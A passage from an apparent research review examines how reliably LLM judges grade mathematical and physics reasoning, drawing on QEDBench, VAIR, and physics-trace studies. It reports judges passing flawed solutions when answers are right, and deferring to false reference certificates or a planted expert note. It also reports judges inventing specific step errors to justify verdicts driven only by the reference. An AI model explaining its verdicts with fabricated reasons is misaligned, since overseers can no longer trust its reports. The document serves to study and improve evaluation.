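The judge would have been right in both cases if the task were only to label solutions as flawed or not, with any score below full marks counted as "flawed". In a third case, it would have missed the flaw under any cutoff, because it gave full marks. A student had to find the area of a triangle with an angle B of 60° and wrote that b/sin B = 2√3, that a + c = 6, and that "by the Law of Cosines" all three sides are 3. The expert gave 9 points and Gemini gave all 14, on the grounds that the student had implied the missing algebra.

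The skipped algebra is valid. The first equation gives b = 3, and the law of cosines then gives 9 = (a + c)² − 3ac = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9 and both a and c must be 3. This is an omitted justification, in the terms used earlier, not an invalid leap. But the marking scheme also required the student to rule out another choice of conditions and state that the triangle was unique, and the student did neither. The expert and the judge disagreed mainly about how much a student has to write down.

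Mao and colleagues sorted all 64 student answers on which Gemini's score differed from the human grade by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was over how heavily to penalize a mistake, in 20 over a logical gap, and in 18 over skipped steps or unusual presentation. None involved a valid alternative method that Gemini had failed to recognize. The researchers describe Gemini as generally more lenient than the human graders, accepting work that was roughly correct.

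Changing the instructions barely helped. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring it lowered exact matches from 37.7% to 35.3%, and combining several verdicts by vote raised them only to 38.8%. Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% when shown two graded answers to the same problem.

### Grading university proofs

A proof task states its conclusion in advance, so a flawed proof usually ends at the right statement, just as a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Because a judge cannot detect such a flaw from the conclusion, proofs are a useful test of whether judges follow an argument.

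*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model judges with experts on proofs that five models wrote for 272 university problems in ten areas of mathematics. The 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference solution.

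The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows a small oversight but not a logical error. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs on the same scale, and the next table shows three of them. The approximate figures in the last column were calculated from the pass rates and the other figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Misses, as a share of proofs the experts failed | False alarms, as a share of proofs the experts passed |
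|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

All three judges were too lenient overall. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama passed three-quarters of them. These judges are now well behind the best models, so newer ones may do better. GPT-5.2 Pro may have had a slight advantage because it drafted the grading rubrics that the experts then revised.

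Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek as the judge closest to the experts in strictness, with a pass rate only 4.5 percentage points higher than theirs. The gap was small partly because DeepSeek's mistakes offset each other. It wrongly passed about 13% of all proofs and wrongly failed about 8%, so it disagreed with the experts on roughly one proof in five. Comparing pass rates therefore shows whether a judge is too lenient on average, but not whether it passes the right proofs.

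The direction of the bias also varied by field. In combinatorics, where proofs often require the solver to construct something new, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek and Grok 4 gave scores averaging about 0.15 below the experts'. The researchers suggest that experts in that field accept routine steps without a full derivation, while the judges penalize proofs for leaving it out. An overall average would again hide some of this variation, because leniency in one field offsets harshness in another.

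### Credit for empty proofs and false claims

Some of the judges' scores are hard to defend under any standard. When a solver ran out of time, its output sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. The human graders gave these outputs 0. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one 0.5 and another 0.25. It wrote that the first contained no mathematical argument but earned credit for reproducing the problem.

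In another case, the solver had to construct a function that belongs to the family of functions L^p but to no other family L^q. GPT-5.2 Pro identified that the proposed function also belongs to L^q whenever q is smaller than p, so it fails the requirement, but still gave it 0.5. That score is below the pass mark, so a yes-or-no verdict would have been right. A Claude model made a more serious mistake on a graph theory problem. It gave 0.9, a pass, to a proof that left out a necessary assumption, that the graph is connected, while the expert gave the proof 0.5.

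The judges had to give a score first and explain it only in response to a second prompt, so a judge that described a fatal flaw in its explanation may not have detected that flaw when it chose the score. But Gonzalez and colleagues also inspected runs in which judges could write an analysis, sometimes before scoring, and often found the same mismatch between serious criticism and a generous score.

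They report that judges often gave partial credit for convincing structure to proofs that experts penalized for relying on a false premise or proving something irrelevant. One problem in the benchmark shows how a judge could reward a proof of a false statement. A descent in a permutation is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, and E(n, k) is the number of permutations of 1 to n with exactly k descents. The task is to prove that the alternating sum E(n, 0) − E(n, 1) + E(n, 2) − … equals the number of alternating permutations, which go up, down, up and so on.

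The claimed equation is false for every even n, and for odd n it is true only up to a sign. For n = 2, the only permutations are 12, with no descents, and 21, with one, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. But 12 is alternating, so the number of alternating permutations is 1. Under the expert rubric, only solvers who treat odd and even n separately can get full marks. Under a stricter rubric, modelled on a university course, a solver who claims the equation for all n without addressing the contradiction gets only 0.25. A judge that only checks whether the proof reaches the requested statement would reward that solver.

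GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' scores almost as well under the stricter rubric (0.67) as under the expert rubric (0.69). The researchers conclude that judges largely ignore stricter instructions. But the experts graded only with their own rubric, so a judge that followed the stricter one perfectly would also have matched their scores less closely.

### An audit with close agreement

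Other researchers have found much closer agreement. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested whether language models could still justify their answers after part of their cache, which stores data about the text so far, was deleted to save memory. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning was fully correct. A graduate-level researcher independently labelled 400 of the outputs, 100 each from competition mathematics, science questions, medical calculations and searches through long documents.

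| Graders | Outputs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human and Claude | 400 | 94.6% | 0.89 |
| First human and Gemini | 400 | 95.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude and Gemini | 400 | 94.2% | 0.88 |
| First human and second human | 50 | 96.0% | 0.92 |

Both judges agreed with the first human almost as well as the second human did, likely in part because the flaws were unusually blatant. The researchers examined 89 mathematics solutions in which one of the compression methods had left a correct answer with faulty reasoning. In 94% of them, the model started from the answer and built an unsupported derivation around it. The labels were also simple, because anything incomplete, contradictory or missing counted as "not fully correct".

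Most of the remaining disagreements were borderline cases in which the solver got part of the setup right but skipped a key step, took an unsupported shortcut, or justified a correct answer incompletely. Human graders also differ with one another on such cases, and a judge's verdict on them can change with the prompt.

In one medical calculation, the model calculated a body mass index of about 18.1 and classed this as within the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9. It then used the patient's actual weight and correctly calculated how fast the kidneys were clearing creatinine, a waste product. Claude labelled the reasoning correct, but the human grader disagreed because 18.1 is below 18.5. A grader who counted only errors that affect the answer could agree with Claude, but under the researchers' own standard Claude should have caught the mistake.

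### Why close agreement can hide the hard cases

Agreement is easy to reach when almost every case has the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a model's analysis included a required step, yet their kappa was only 0.14. Nearly all the steps were present, so annotators who always answered "present" would have agreed about as often. The researchers reasonably attribute the low kappa to this imbalance, but it also makes the 97% weak evidence of whether the annotators could recognize the same missing steps.

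*AgentLTL* (2026) compares an LLM judge with a formal test of whether an AI agent's answer was supported by the information it had gathered. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. Because the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the formal test only 20.9%, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09. The figures also imply that the formal test accepted fewer than half of the answers the judge accepted. This conflicts with the paper's suggestion that the judge required everything the formal test did and more. If that were so, the formal test would have accepted all of those answers, and the two would have agreed on about 86% of traces.

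Kappa reveals these cases, but a judge can have a high kappa and still perform poorly on unsound correct solutions. Suppose experts label 1,000 solutions and find that 600 have a correct answer and sound reasoning, 350 have a wrong answer and flawed reasoning, and 50 have a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Two judges then grade all 1,000.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions passed, out of 600 | 582 | 552 |
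| Wrong answers flagged, out of 350 | 343 | 343 |
| Unsound correct solutions flagged, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement with the experts | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Kappa, all solutions | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Kappa, correct answers only | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Judge B catches 40 of the 50 solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, while judge A catches only 10. The two still look equally good across the whole set because these solutions make up just 5% of it, so even a judge that missed all of them could agree with the experts 95% of the time. B isn't better for every purpose, since it raises 48 false alarms on correct answers and A raises 18.

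Researchers can distinguish the two judges only if they report misses and false alarms separately for solutions with correct answers. Ai and colleagues report agreement by subject area, but their figures combine correct and wrong answers. They deliberately included outputs from different compression methods and with different reasoning labels, so their sample probably contained many more correct answers with unsound reasoning than an ordinary sample would. This makes the problem less severe than in the example, but we still can't tell from a kappa of 0.89 how many of those unsound solutions Claude caught.

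The disagreement rate also affects how precisely readers can interpret the results. On competition mathematics, Claude judged the reasoning unsound behind 4.3% of the uncompressed model's correct answers and 65.5% of its correct answers after compression with one method. If Claude's error rate is around 5%, false alarms could account for much of the first figure but could not plausibly explain the second.

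### Agreement between judges

Researchers sometimes compare two LLM judges with each other because it is cheaper than hiring experts. Disagreement means at least one judge is wrong under the chosen standard, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, since both may have made the same mistake. For example, a second judge would agree perfectly with Judge A if it missed the same 40 solutions and raised the same false alarms.

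In the legal study, the model judges agreed with each other more than the human annotators did. When grading how thoroughly a model had carried out each step, the three judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, while the three annotators reached only 0.09. Like kappa, this measure corrects for chance agreement. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The annotators agreed too little for these correlations to show whether the judges were accurate, and the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show it either.

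The judges agreed much less about whether an analysis was concise, with an alpha of 0.08. On a five-point scale, Claude's scores averaged about half a point below the human consensus and DeepSeek's about half a point above it. GPT-5.5's average matched the consensus almost exactly, but its correlation with the consensus was only 0.23, slightly lower than that of the other two, so it was no better at identifying which analyses people found concise.

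## Why judges pass flawed reasoning when the answer is right

A judge that can solve a problem can compare its own answer with the solution's and, if they match, check the steps less strictly because they are probably fine. Sun and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias. It would explain how a judge can agree closely with human graders on a mixed set of solutions and still miss most of those that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

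In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the student must find how far he rode between the stops. The solution correctly says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek R1, acting as the judge, identified the gap but attributed it to subtraction the student must have done "internally", and gave full marks. If the student had written 24 miles, the judge would probably have marked the same gap as the error.

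### Planted flaws behind correct answers

Sun and colleagues built their VAIR dataset so that a judge could not succeed just by solving the problem. They introduced one of four flaws into sound solutions to grade-school and competition problems, keeping the original answers. The table illustrates the flaws with invented solutions to the earlier problem about Mia, who buys four pens at 3 dollars each with a 20-dollar note.

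| Flaw | Number | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | Removed a fact from the problem but not from the solution | The problem no longer gives the price, but the solution still uses 3 dollars |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | Put the steps in random order | "20 − 12 = 8. 4 × 3 = 12." |
| Missing step | 228 | Deleted an essential step | "She pays with 20 dollars, so the change is 8 dollars." |
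| Circular reasoning | 256 | Had a model assert the answer without deriving it | "The change must be 8 dollars, the only value that can be the change." |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions under instructions to sound authoritative and avoid real arithmetic. The researchers checked all 1,001 flawed items by hand.

The judges graded each solution on the 0-to-3 scale described earlier, where any grade below 3 counts as a flag. As controls, they graded 861 undamaged solutions and 861 solutions to the same problems in which Gemini had deliberately made a mistake and reached a wrong answer. They also solved the 861 problems themselves.

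All nine judges solved at least 94.7% of the problems, passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They all did worse on the VAIR solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Of these, o1 flagged only 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%.

The judges might have recognized the wrong solutions by Gemini's writing style. To test this, the researchers had Gemini write 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the original solutions, and five judges flagged between 89% and 99.6% of them. Style therefore explains little of the gap, although it may have helped Claude Opus 4.7, which missed 11% of the new wrong solutions but only about 3% of the earlier ones.

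Sun and colleagues gave 195 American adults the same tasks, using only grade-school problems. Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. GPT-5's gap was more than 40 points. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving problems.

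Despite their small gap, the human participants were not better graders than every model. They passed only 83.1% of the sound solutions, so they were more suspicious in general. On solutions with right answers, their balanced accuracy was about 0.79, compared with at most 0.74 for GPT-5 and at least 0.87 for Claude Fable 5, even though the models also had to grade harder problems.

### Are shuffled and missing steps really flaws?

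A judge that gives full marks to a shuffled solution may have understood it by putting the steps back in order. Solutions with shuffled or missing steps contain only true statements, so most of them should pass under the standard that Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges, which counts only false statements as errors. If judges pass these solutions just because they are using a more lenient standard, their verdicts are not evidence of bias.

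This objection is weaker for shuffled steps because Sun and colleagues told the judges how to grade them. Their grading prompt includes an example of jumbled steps that gets a 1, though that score may seem harsh.

No worked example shows a missing step. The rubric mentions "logical leaps", but a judge has to decide whether an omitted subtraction counts as one. The human participants, who scored close to chance on these cases, had the same rubric and examples. When people and models both pass these solutions, the most likely explanation is that the task does not make clear how much a student must write down.

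The objection about shuffled and missing steps can't explain all of the judges' failures. Solutions with those flaws make up 487 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. GPT-5 passed about 484 flawed solutions, so in principle all of its failures could be disputed cases. But o1 passed about 749, which must include at least 262 of the 514 solutions with a missing premise or circular reasoning, flaws that no reasonable standard would excuse.

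The objection is much stronger for the best judge, Claude Fable 5. It passed about 166 flawed solutions, and 228 solutions had a missing step, so missing steps could account for all of its errors. All nine judges did poorly on missing steps, while Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the others on missing premises and shuffled steps. Much of Claude Fable 5's remaining error may therefore be a disagreement about omitted justifications.

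The flaws also differ between the main test and the control. The solutions with wrong answers contain arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misreadings, which may be easier to notice than a missing line. The drop from 97% or more to 25% or 52% may therefore not be due to the answer alone. To isolate the answer's effect, the researchers needed to change only the answer and keep the reasoning the same.

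### What the judges wrote while grading

A separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified the reasoning each judge wrote before giving a grade. It labeled whether the judge had solved the problem independently or traced the solution step by step, and whether the judge had missed the flaw, noticed it but excused it, or penalized it.

Judges often solved the problem first. When the answer was right, they frequently overlooked or excused the flaw. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 graded a shuffled solution to a problem about a man watching a 52-hour show. It recalculated every value, confirmed the answer of 19 hours, and wrote that the order was "not ideal" but that the solution had no real logical flaw.

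These classifications are rough. On 100 hand-labelled examples, Claude Haiku 5.5's labels matched the researchers' 73% of the time for how the judge had worked (a kappa of about 0.45) and 75% of the time for how it had treated the flaw. Haiku's instructions also defined independent solving as solving the problem, matching the answer and then glossing over the steps, so the category partly assumes the conclusion. For the closed models, Haiku had only summaries of the reasoning.

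The earlier published example, about 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks, is also less clear than it first looks. The circular solution appeals to a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote this equation. But the solution does say that 20 and its double make up the set of 60, which is true and verifies the answer. A judge could reasonably accept a guess followed by a check, despite the nonsense around it.

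### Reading and changing the judge's internal state

A judge's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in four open models. They recorded the activations at the end of each solution, just before the judge began its evaluation, and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from them whether the solution's reasoning was sound.

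The researchers first trained the probe on cases the judge had graded correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's accuracy was about 89% on new cases of the same kind, but below 50% on flawed solutions that had fooled the judge. The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

The probe could have scored low for a simpler reason, which is that it learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of whether the solution was sound. The two always matched in the training cases, where the judge had passed every sound solution and flagged every flawed one. A probe that predicts the verdict would necessarily fail on the fooled cases, where the judge passed flawed solutions. A second probe partly answers this objection. It was trained on all the cases, including the fooled ones, and still did little better than chance on those.

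The researchers also applied probes at ten points during the judge's evaluation. In the cases where the judge was fooled, the estimated probability that it represented the solution as valid rose from around 0.5 at the start to above 0.8 just before the verdict. The rise is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose cases that ended in a pass. The starting value is more informative, since it suggests that the judge was undecided when it finished reading the solution.

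The results vary greatly by type of flaw. This table shows the shares of flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B and the probe identified.

| Flaw | Judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

The judge's activations contain plenty of information about whether the steps are out of order, yet the judge rarely penalizes disordered steps. Sun and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias overriding what the model has detected. But a judge that noticed the disorder and considered it harmless would behave the same way, and GPT-5.4's remark about the 52-hour show fits this explanation.

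Missing premises are different because the judge and the probe miss about the same share of them. Confirming the answer can't fully explain these misses either, since nobody can derive an answer from a problem that lacks a necessary fact. The judge may have memorized the original problem, or it may take the missing number from the solution without checking where it came from.

Finally, the researchers took flawed solutions that the judge had accepted, chose those with whole-number answers, and added 1 to each answer without changing the reasoning. In some runs, the judge read the changed text. In others, it read the original text, but the researchers replaced the judge's activations at the answer with those from the changed version, a technique called causal patching. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

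| Judge | Changed text | Patching, all layers | Patching, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This is the study's best evidence that a correct answer helps flawed reasoning pass, because the reasoning was identical in both versions. The effect appeared for all four flaws, with no significant difference between them. But changing the answer makes the solution wrong, so a judge can reject it without detecting the original flaw. In one example, the student cited invented axioms to simplify an algebraic expression. GPT-oss-20B rejected the version with the changed answer because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and did not mention the axioms. The experiment therefore shows that judges rely on the answer, but not that the correct answer kept them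 from finding the flaw.

In another example, the judge accepted even a wrong answer. Firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have collected $2,100 in three hours, so they need nine hours in total. The solution offered only invented principles, and the researchers changed its answer to 10. GPT-oss-20B noted that the explanation was unclear, but assumed the answer was correct and passed the solution.

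### Models trained to check steps

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in three process reward models, even though these models learn to score individual steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. Among these flawed solutions, it caught 91% of the circular ones and 49% of those with a missing step. The other two models caught fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers.

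The researchers offer two possible reasons. A model that scores one step at a time may give too little weight to earlier steps, and a step that follows a gap can look fine by itself. The training labels may also be wrong. With the Monte Carlo method described earlier, a strong model can often fill a gap or reorder jumbled steps and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step is labeled correct. Neither explanation requires the process reward model to solve the problem itself, and the researchers did not test either.

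### Telling the judge the correct answer

The VAIR judges had to find the answer themselves. Yeadon and colleagues studied what happens when judges are given the answer, using natural errors in physics solutions instead of planted ones. Their eight judges read the same 237 traces several times, with different information about the answer. The table shows average results. The last column is the share of flawed traces for which the judge identified the exact step where the first error occurred.

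| What the judge knows | Balanced accuracy | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| A proposed answer that may be wrong | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The correct answer, certified as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Giving the judges the certified answer raised their balanced accuracy by 0.159. That increase could come from better checking of the reasoning or simply from comparing the trace's answer with the certified one. To distinguish between the two, Yeadon and colleagues looked at traces with right answers and traces with wrong answers separately.

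Giving judges the certified answer raised their average sensitivity by 0.299 on traces with a wrong answer. On the 24 traces with a right answer but an error in the reasoning, sensitivity fell by 0.083, from about 0.52 to 0.44 (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.196 to +0.030). The interval includes zero, so this does not establish that the answer made judges worse at finding these errors. But a large improvement is unlikely, at least for errors like these, even though the prompt included a warning that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

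Showing the judges that the answer was right also made them better at passing sound traces. Among traces with right answers, this gain almost exactly offset the loss in sensitivity, and balanced accuracy went from 0.586 to 0.597. With or without this information, the average judge was only slightly better than guessing at telling sound from unsound reasoning behind a right answer.

Even with the certified answer, the judges averaged 0.796, well below the 0.888 of the mechanical answer check described earlier. The judges had all the information the check uses, plus the full working.

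The locations of the flags also suggest that the judges worked backwards from the answer. Judges given the certified answer missed 17% of the errors, compared with 38% without it, but they flagged a step after the first error in 35% of all flawed traces, up from 21%. A judge that knows the conclusion is wrong may look for the mistake near the end. Yeadon and colleagues note that their design cannot confirm this.

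When judges learned the answer after giving a first verdict, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the previously passed traces that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. To account for judges changing their minds simply because they were asked again, the researchers subtracted the results of a control in which judges reconsidered without learning the answer. Learning the answer also raised the share of flags that judges withdrew, by 41 percentage points on sound traces, where withdrawal was right, and by 19 points on correct-answer traces with flawed reasoning, where it was wrong.

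Sensitivity did not rise for any kind of error. Only two of the 24 errors were load-bearing, and for those it fell from 0.875 to about 0.56, or from about 14 correct verdicts out of 16 to nine. Two traces are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign that judges relied on the answer only when the error was harmless.

### Telling the judge a false answer

Traces with right answers differ from traces with wrong answers in other ways too, so Yeadon and colleagues next kept each trace the same and changed only the reference answer. They used seven of the judges, and the prompts again described the reference as known to be correct.

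In the first test, judges saw 82 traces with wrong answers, each certified as correct. The share of traces they flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.711), and 0.389 lower than with no reference answer at all. The false certificate therefore removed the benefit of knowing the right answer and also stopped judges from reporting errors they would have found without a reference.

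In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact step that was flawed before seeing any reference answer. The judges passed only two of these traces when shown the true answer, but 98 when shown the false one. Even the two best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, flagged well under a third of the traces that carried a false certificate.

The researchers then reversed the test. They took 50 sound traces and certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the share of traces flagged by 58.0 percentage points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). In 199 cases, a judge flagged a trace that it had passed when the right answer was certified. The judge could fairly have reported that the conclusion conflicted with the reference, but in 165 of these cases (83%) it blamed an earlier step. The judges had evidently found errors in reasoning that the human and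 model annotators considered sound.

These invented errors make a judge's explanation unreliable evidence that it checked the argument. A judge can name a specific step and give a reason for rejecting it when its only basis is a conflict with the reference.

False certificates also occur by accident, because some of the original reference answers to these physics questions were wrong. The judge is in the same position as in the first test if a model reproduces a wrong reference answer, and as in the second if the model answers correctly.

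A related experiment suggests that access to better evidence does not necessarily solve the problem. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows. But when given a note in which a supposed expert said the run had failed, the judge deferred to the note and failed the run, giving it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

### Is it irrational to trust the answer?

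Yeadon and colleagues point out that a judge may be right to use a reliable reference answer as evidence. In their data, 45% of all 237 traces contained an error, but only 16% of those with a right answer did. When the reference shows that an answer is right, a judge should therefore estimate a lower probability of an error, even before it reads any steps.

A judge can also have good reason to withdraw a flag when the answer is right. Among traces with right answers, the average judge without a reference answer flagged about 52% of those with unsound reasoning and 34% of those with sound reasoning. At those rates, the 24 unsound and 130 sound traces would produce about 12 correct flags and 45 false alarms, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A judge would therefore get more verdicts right by withdrawing most of its flags.

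But a judge could get most of these traces right without checking the argument, simply by passing all of them. A user who already knows that the answers are right needs information about the steps, and a judge that falls back on the answer doesn't provide it. The false certificates are harder to excuse in the 98 cases where the judge had already identified the actual error, because an independent check of that step should have counted for more than a claim about the conclusion.

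### Models judging their own flawed explanations

Judges might do better if asked directly whether a correct answer has flawed reasoning behind it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models answer questions correctly but give a false explanation. The prompt's example was that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. Each model then judged whether its own response had the correct answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning.

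On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 answered yes only 47% of the time, while GPT-4o always did. In a second test, each model wrote a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then had to judge whether a key step was missing. The models averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing. As with VAIR, omissions were the hardest flaws for models to recognize.

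These percentages measure how often a model agrees with itself, not how often it is right. If it tried to write a false explanation and accidentally wrote a valid one, "no" would be the correct verdict. The prompt for the second test contains the same mistake. Its example of incomplete reasoning picks 11 as the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say the explanation must also rule out divisibility by 5. But 11 is less than 5 × 5, so checking 2 and 3 is enough, and the explanation is complete.

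The first test is also easier than ordinary judging in one respect, because the question names the flaw that the judge should look for. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%, yet 21% of the responses still got a "no". Some of those "no" verdicts may have been correct.

Consistency doesn't make a model reliable either. In a medical comparison, models that were more consistent across the full set of 12 tests also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified in earlier AI consultations. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. The comparison included so few models that some other difference between them could easily explain the link.

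### When reasoning makes a wrong answer convincing

The reasoning also influences how judges assess the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether an answer was correct, first showing them only the answer and then the answer with its reasoning. The judges had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without writing any analysis first.

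The table shows how often three judges accepted wrong answers to factual questions. The percentages are calculated from the published rates. A small model (Qwen3-8B) and a much larger one (DeepSeek-V3.1) wrote the answers.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B, answer only | Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
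| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

The small judge accepted far more wrong answers when it could read the reasoning, whichever model had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the small model's reasoning to catch mistakes, but it also became stricter overall, rejecting 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. DeepSeek's reasoning misled all three judges. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong.

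Weak judges in mathematics also accepted more wrong answers when they were given the reasoning. On a set of 140 competition answers, half of them wrong, Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answer unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Replacing some of the true sentences with false ones usually reduced acceptance, but replacing more of them did not consistently reduce it further. The judges seem to have reacted at least partly to whether the text read smoothly.

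These judges are older models that had no chance to work through the problem before replying, and the experiment asked them about the answer, not the reasoning. It still helps explain why judges have difficulty when a correct answer comes with a fluent explanation. If a flawed solution reaches the right answer in confident prose, a judge that can solve the problem may trust the steps because the answer is right, and a judge that can't may trust the answer because the steps read well.

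### Whether to show the judge the reference answer

A reference answer helps a judge a great deal in deciding whether a solution contains any error, because a wrong answer means there is at least one. But a program can usually compare the answers without a judge. The judge is needed for solutions whose answers match the reference, and Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence that the reference helps it find errors in those.

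In the prompts described earlier, Ziashahabi and colleagues and Mang and colleagues both gave their judges the reference answer. Both groups were looking for flaws behind correct answers, so every solution matched the reference. The match therefore could not help the judge identify unsound solutions and could only make it more trusting. The reference might still help a judge follow a derivation it could not have completed itself, but neither group compared its results with those of a judge that had not seen the answer.

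Hiding the reference is therefore the better default, but it is only a partial fix. The VAIR judges never saw a reference and still passed many flawed solutions, presumably because they could easily solve the grade-school and competition problems themselves. Judges can also see the final answer in the trace itself. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their judges one step at a time, with later steps hidden, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614. Judges may use the final answer even when nobody has confirmed it, but the drop could also come from the extra false alarms that step-by-step verdicts produce.

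A researcher can ask the judge for a verdict, then reveal the correct answer, ask for a second verdict, and keep both. In the physics study, this order gave the highest share of correctly located errors. Keeping the first verdict matters because judges withdrew some correct flags once they knew that the answer was right.

Yeadon and colleagues also recommend their false certificates as an easy way to test any judge. If changing only the reference answer changes the verdict on the same trace, the verdict depends on more than the reasoning. They advise researchers to report separate figures for right and wrong answers, results without the reference answer, and how often the judge located the error.

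## False alarms and the effect of prompt wording

A wrong reference answer can make a judge reject sound reasoning, but judges also raise many false alarms when they have no reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight judges the same prompt and the same 237 physics traces, with no reference answer. Individual judges flagged from 23% to almost 95% of the traces.

| Judge | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
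|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |

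DeepSeek has the highest sensitivity only because it flags almost every trace. A program that flagged 94.5% of the traces at random would have a sensitivity of about 0.945 and a specificity of about 0.055, and DeepSeek did only slightly better. It flagged 104 traces correctly and 120 incorrectly, so 46% of the traces it flagged contained an error, compared with 45% of all traces. Claude Fable 5 caught fewer errors, but about 77 of its 82 flags were correct.

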